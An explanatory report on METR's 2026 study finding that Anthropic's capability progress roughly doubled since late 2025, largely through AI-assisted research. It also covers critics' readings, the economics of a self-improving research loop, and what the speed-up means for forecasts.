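The strongest evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined data that AI companies normally keep secret. According to Zvi, who quotes the report at length, the data included benchmark scores for internal models, measures of how efficient the training methods were, figures on computing power and headcount, code records, and spending on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

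METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models, and 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version still gave about a twofold speed-up. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

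METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 consists of about 0.7 from AI and 0.2 from everything else, so without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is secret. The public part goes as follows:

- Training computation grew no faster than before, so it can't explain the change.
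- Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR doubts that they explain why it has lasted.
- It began at about the time when Claude became able to write code for hours without help.
- Early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

The timing is the weakest of these arguments, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI may have caused little of the speed-up at the start and most of it by the following autumn. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

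Evidence from earlier in the year points in the same direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's staff were merging about eight times as much code as in earlier years, and warned that this overstated the real gain. Kwa (2026) used economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. Every model put the gain from coding agents alone above twofold, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. In a simple case where code counts for a third of what goes into research and the other two thirds stay the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2.

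Kwa and colleagues had predicted something like this. In March 2025 they wrote that substantial automation of AI research was likely once the time horizon reached tens of hours, which it did in 2026. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because METR's team and Greenblatt reported a result they didn't expect, they are somewhat less likely to have gone looking for it.

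### How far can the study be trusted?

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, conceded that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

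Toby Ord reads the public scores differently. Mythos came out of a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. He may well be right, but outsiders can't weigh that evidence, so anyone who relies only on public evidence should take Ord's estimate seriously.

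The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, gives further reasons why the estimate might be too high. One is that Anthropic's growth rate before October 2025 may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the speed-up even if the present rate is correct.

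According to METR's summary, its staff had thought a marked speed-up unlikely because improvements get harder to find and past progress depended on more computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably. Some of them did grow, and this might explain much of the speed-up. METR's public finding rules out faster growth in training computation, but training a finished model takes only a small part of a company's research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's in 2024 and experiments the other 90%. Anthropic also pays for the chips that run its AI agents. When a company runs more agents, it is correct to say both that AI sped up the research and that the company bought more research. The difference matters for a forecast because a speed-up that comes from buying more lasts only as long as the budget keeps growing.

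Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says in its latest stock-market filing that it has crossed this threshold, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

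### Can AI keep speeding up AI research?

Participants in a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, discussed this question. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers expect rapid acceleration once AI does all the research, while others see AI tools as an ordinary extension of existing software.

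Cunningham and colleagues show what would decide the matter. Better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better methods. But easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more effort. Whether the loop can keep itself going depends on three elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%:

loop strength = (better methods per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability per unit of better methods)

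After the company stops adding people and chips, progress still speeds up if the product is greater than one, but gradually fades if it is less than one.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop reaches this threshold if one more point on the capabilities index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of this gain since coding agents arrived is 9% per point, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.6. They warn that both the data and the model are very uncertain and that the 9% figure has been rising.

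A loop strength of 0.6 is still a great deal. One unit of improvement leads to a further 0.6, which leads to a further 0.36, and so on, and the series adds up to:

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

In the simplest version of the model, methods would eventually improve two and a half times as fast as they would without AI's help, as long as people and chips kept growing at their usual rates. A loop strength of 0.5 would double the pace, and a strength of 0.9 would multiply it by ten. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving twice as fast is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself. Even a modest strengthening of the loop would raise the pace a lot further.

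The most common argument that the loop will weaken is that AI research needs both thinking and experiments. If neither can replace the other, a company that gained a million AI researchers but no chips would have more ideas than it could test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the evidence on how well one can replace the other is inconclusive. Better thinking does somewhat reduce the need for chips, because good researchers choose better experiments and write faster code.

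AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two steps that each take half of the computation, and AI improves just one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the run's total computation to 55% of the original, which makes the run 1.8 times as efficient. No improvement to that step alone can make the run more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited speedup a growth spurt. It's a real possibility, because AI is best at tasks of this sort. On Anthropic's recurring test of making training code run faster, the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

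AI could get rapidly better at making AI, where a computer can check most of the results, without improving nearly as fast at other work. The doubling trend that METR measured covers well-specified tasks, and METR doesn't know whether AI has improved as quickly at messier work.

None of these obstacles is certain to appear. In METR (2026), two of the economists who worked on the model list them, along with shortages of data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

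### What a change of rate does to a forecast

Forecasters who assumed a constant rate of progress now have to specify which rate, and for how long. Suppose a forecaster measured progress before October 2025 and concluded that some ability was two, five or ten years away. The table shows how long the ability would take to arrive at different multiples of that earlier pace. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the pace is already double the earlier one and doubles every year.

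| Pace compared with before October 2025 | 2 years away | 5 years away | 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.5 years | 3.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 1.4 years | 3.6 years | 7.1 years |
| 1.9 (the index) | 1.1 years | 2.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 0.7 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 now, doubling every year | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

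The lowest and highest figures differ by less than a year for something two years away, but by more than four years for something ten years away. An accelerating pace brings the more distant event closer still. 80,000 Hours describes a more extreme case, in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If that continued, progress would become infinite after two years, as von Foerster's projected population did. Chip shortages would interrupt this first, but nobody knows how soon.

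METR's recent time-horizon doubling time of three and a half months already covers models from late 2025 and 2026, so halving it because Anthropic sped up would count the same speed-up twice. It would make more sense to halve the doubling time in a forecast based only on models from before October 2025. The study also covers only one company, and if Anthropic was partly catching up, progress in the world's best AI has sped up less than Anthropic's.

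METR's finding also weakens the case for the model that ties the time horizon to computing power, since Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training computation. If AI is now doing part of the research, a slowdown in chips after 2028 should delay progress less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated. It would still cause some delay, because AI systems need chips to do research.

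The next year should show whether METR or Ord read the public scores correctly. The forum user estimated that the newer trend on Anthropic's index was 29 points a year, 1.9 times an older rate of about 15. Ord's reading is that the lasting rate is about 21 points a year and the other eight points came from the one-time jump. If Ord is right, Anthropic's scores should rise by about 21 points between October 2026 and October 2027, and if METR is right, by 29 or more.
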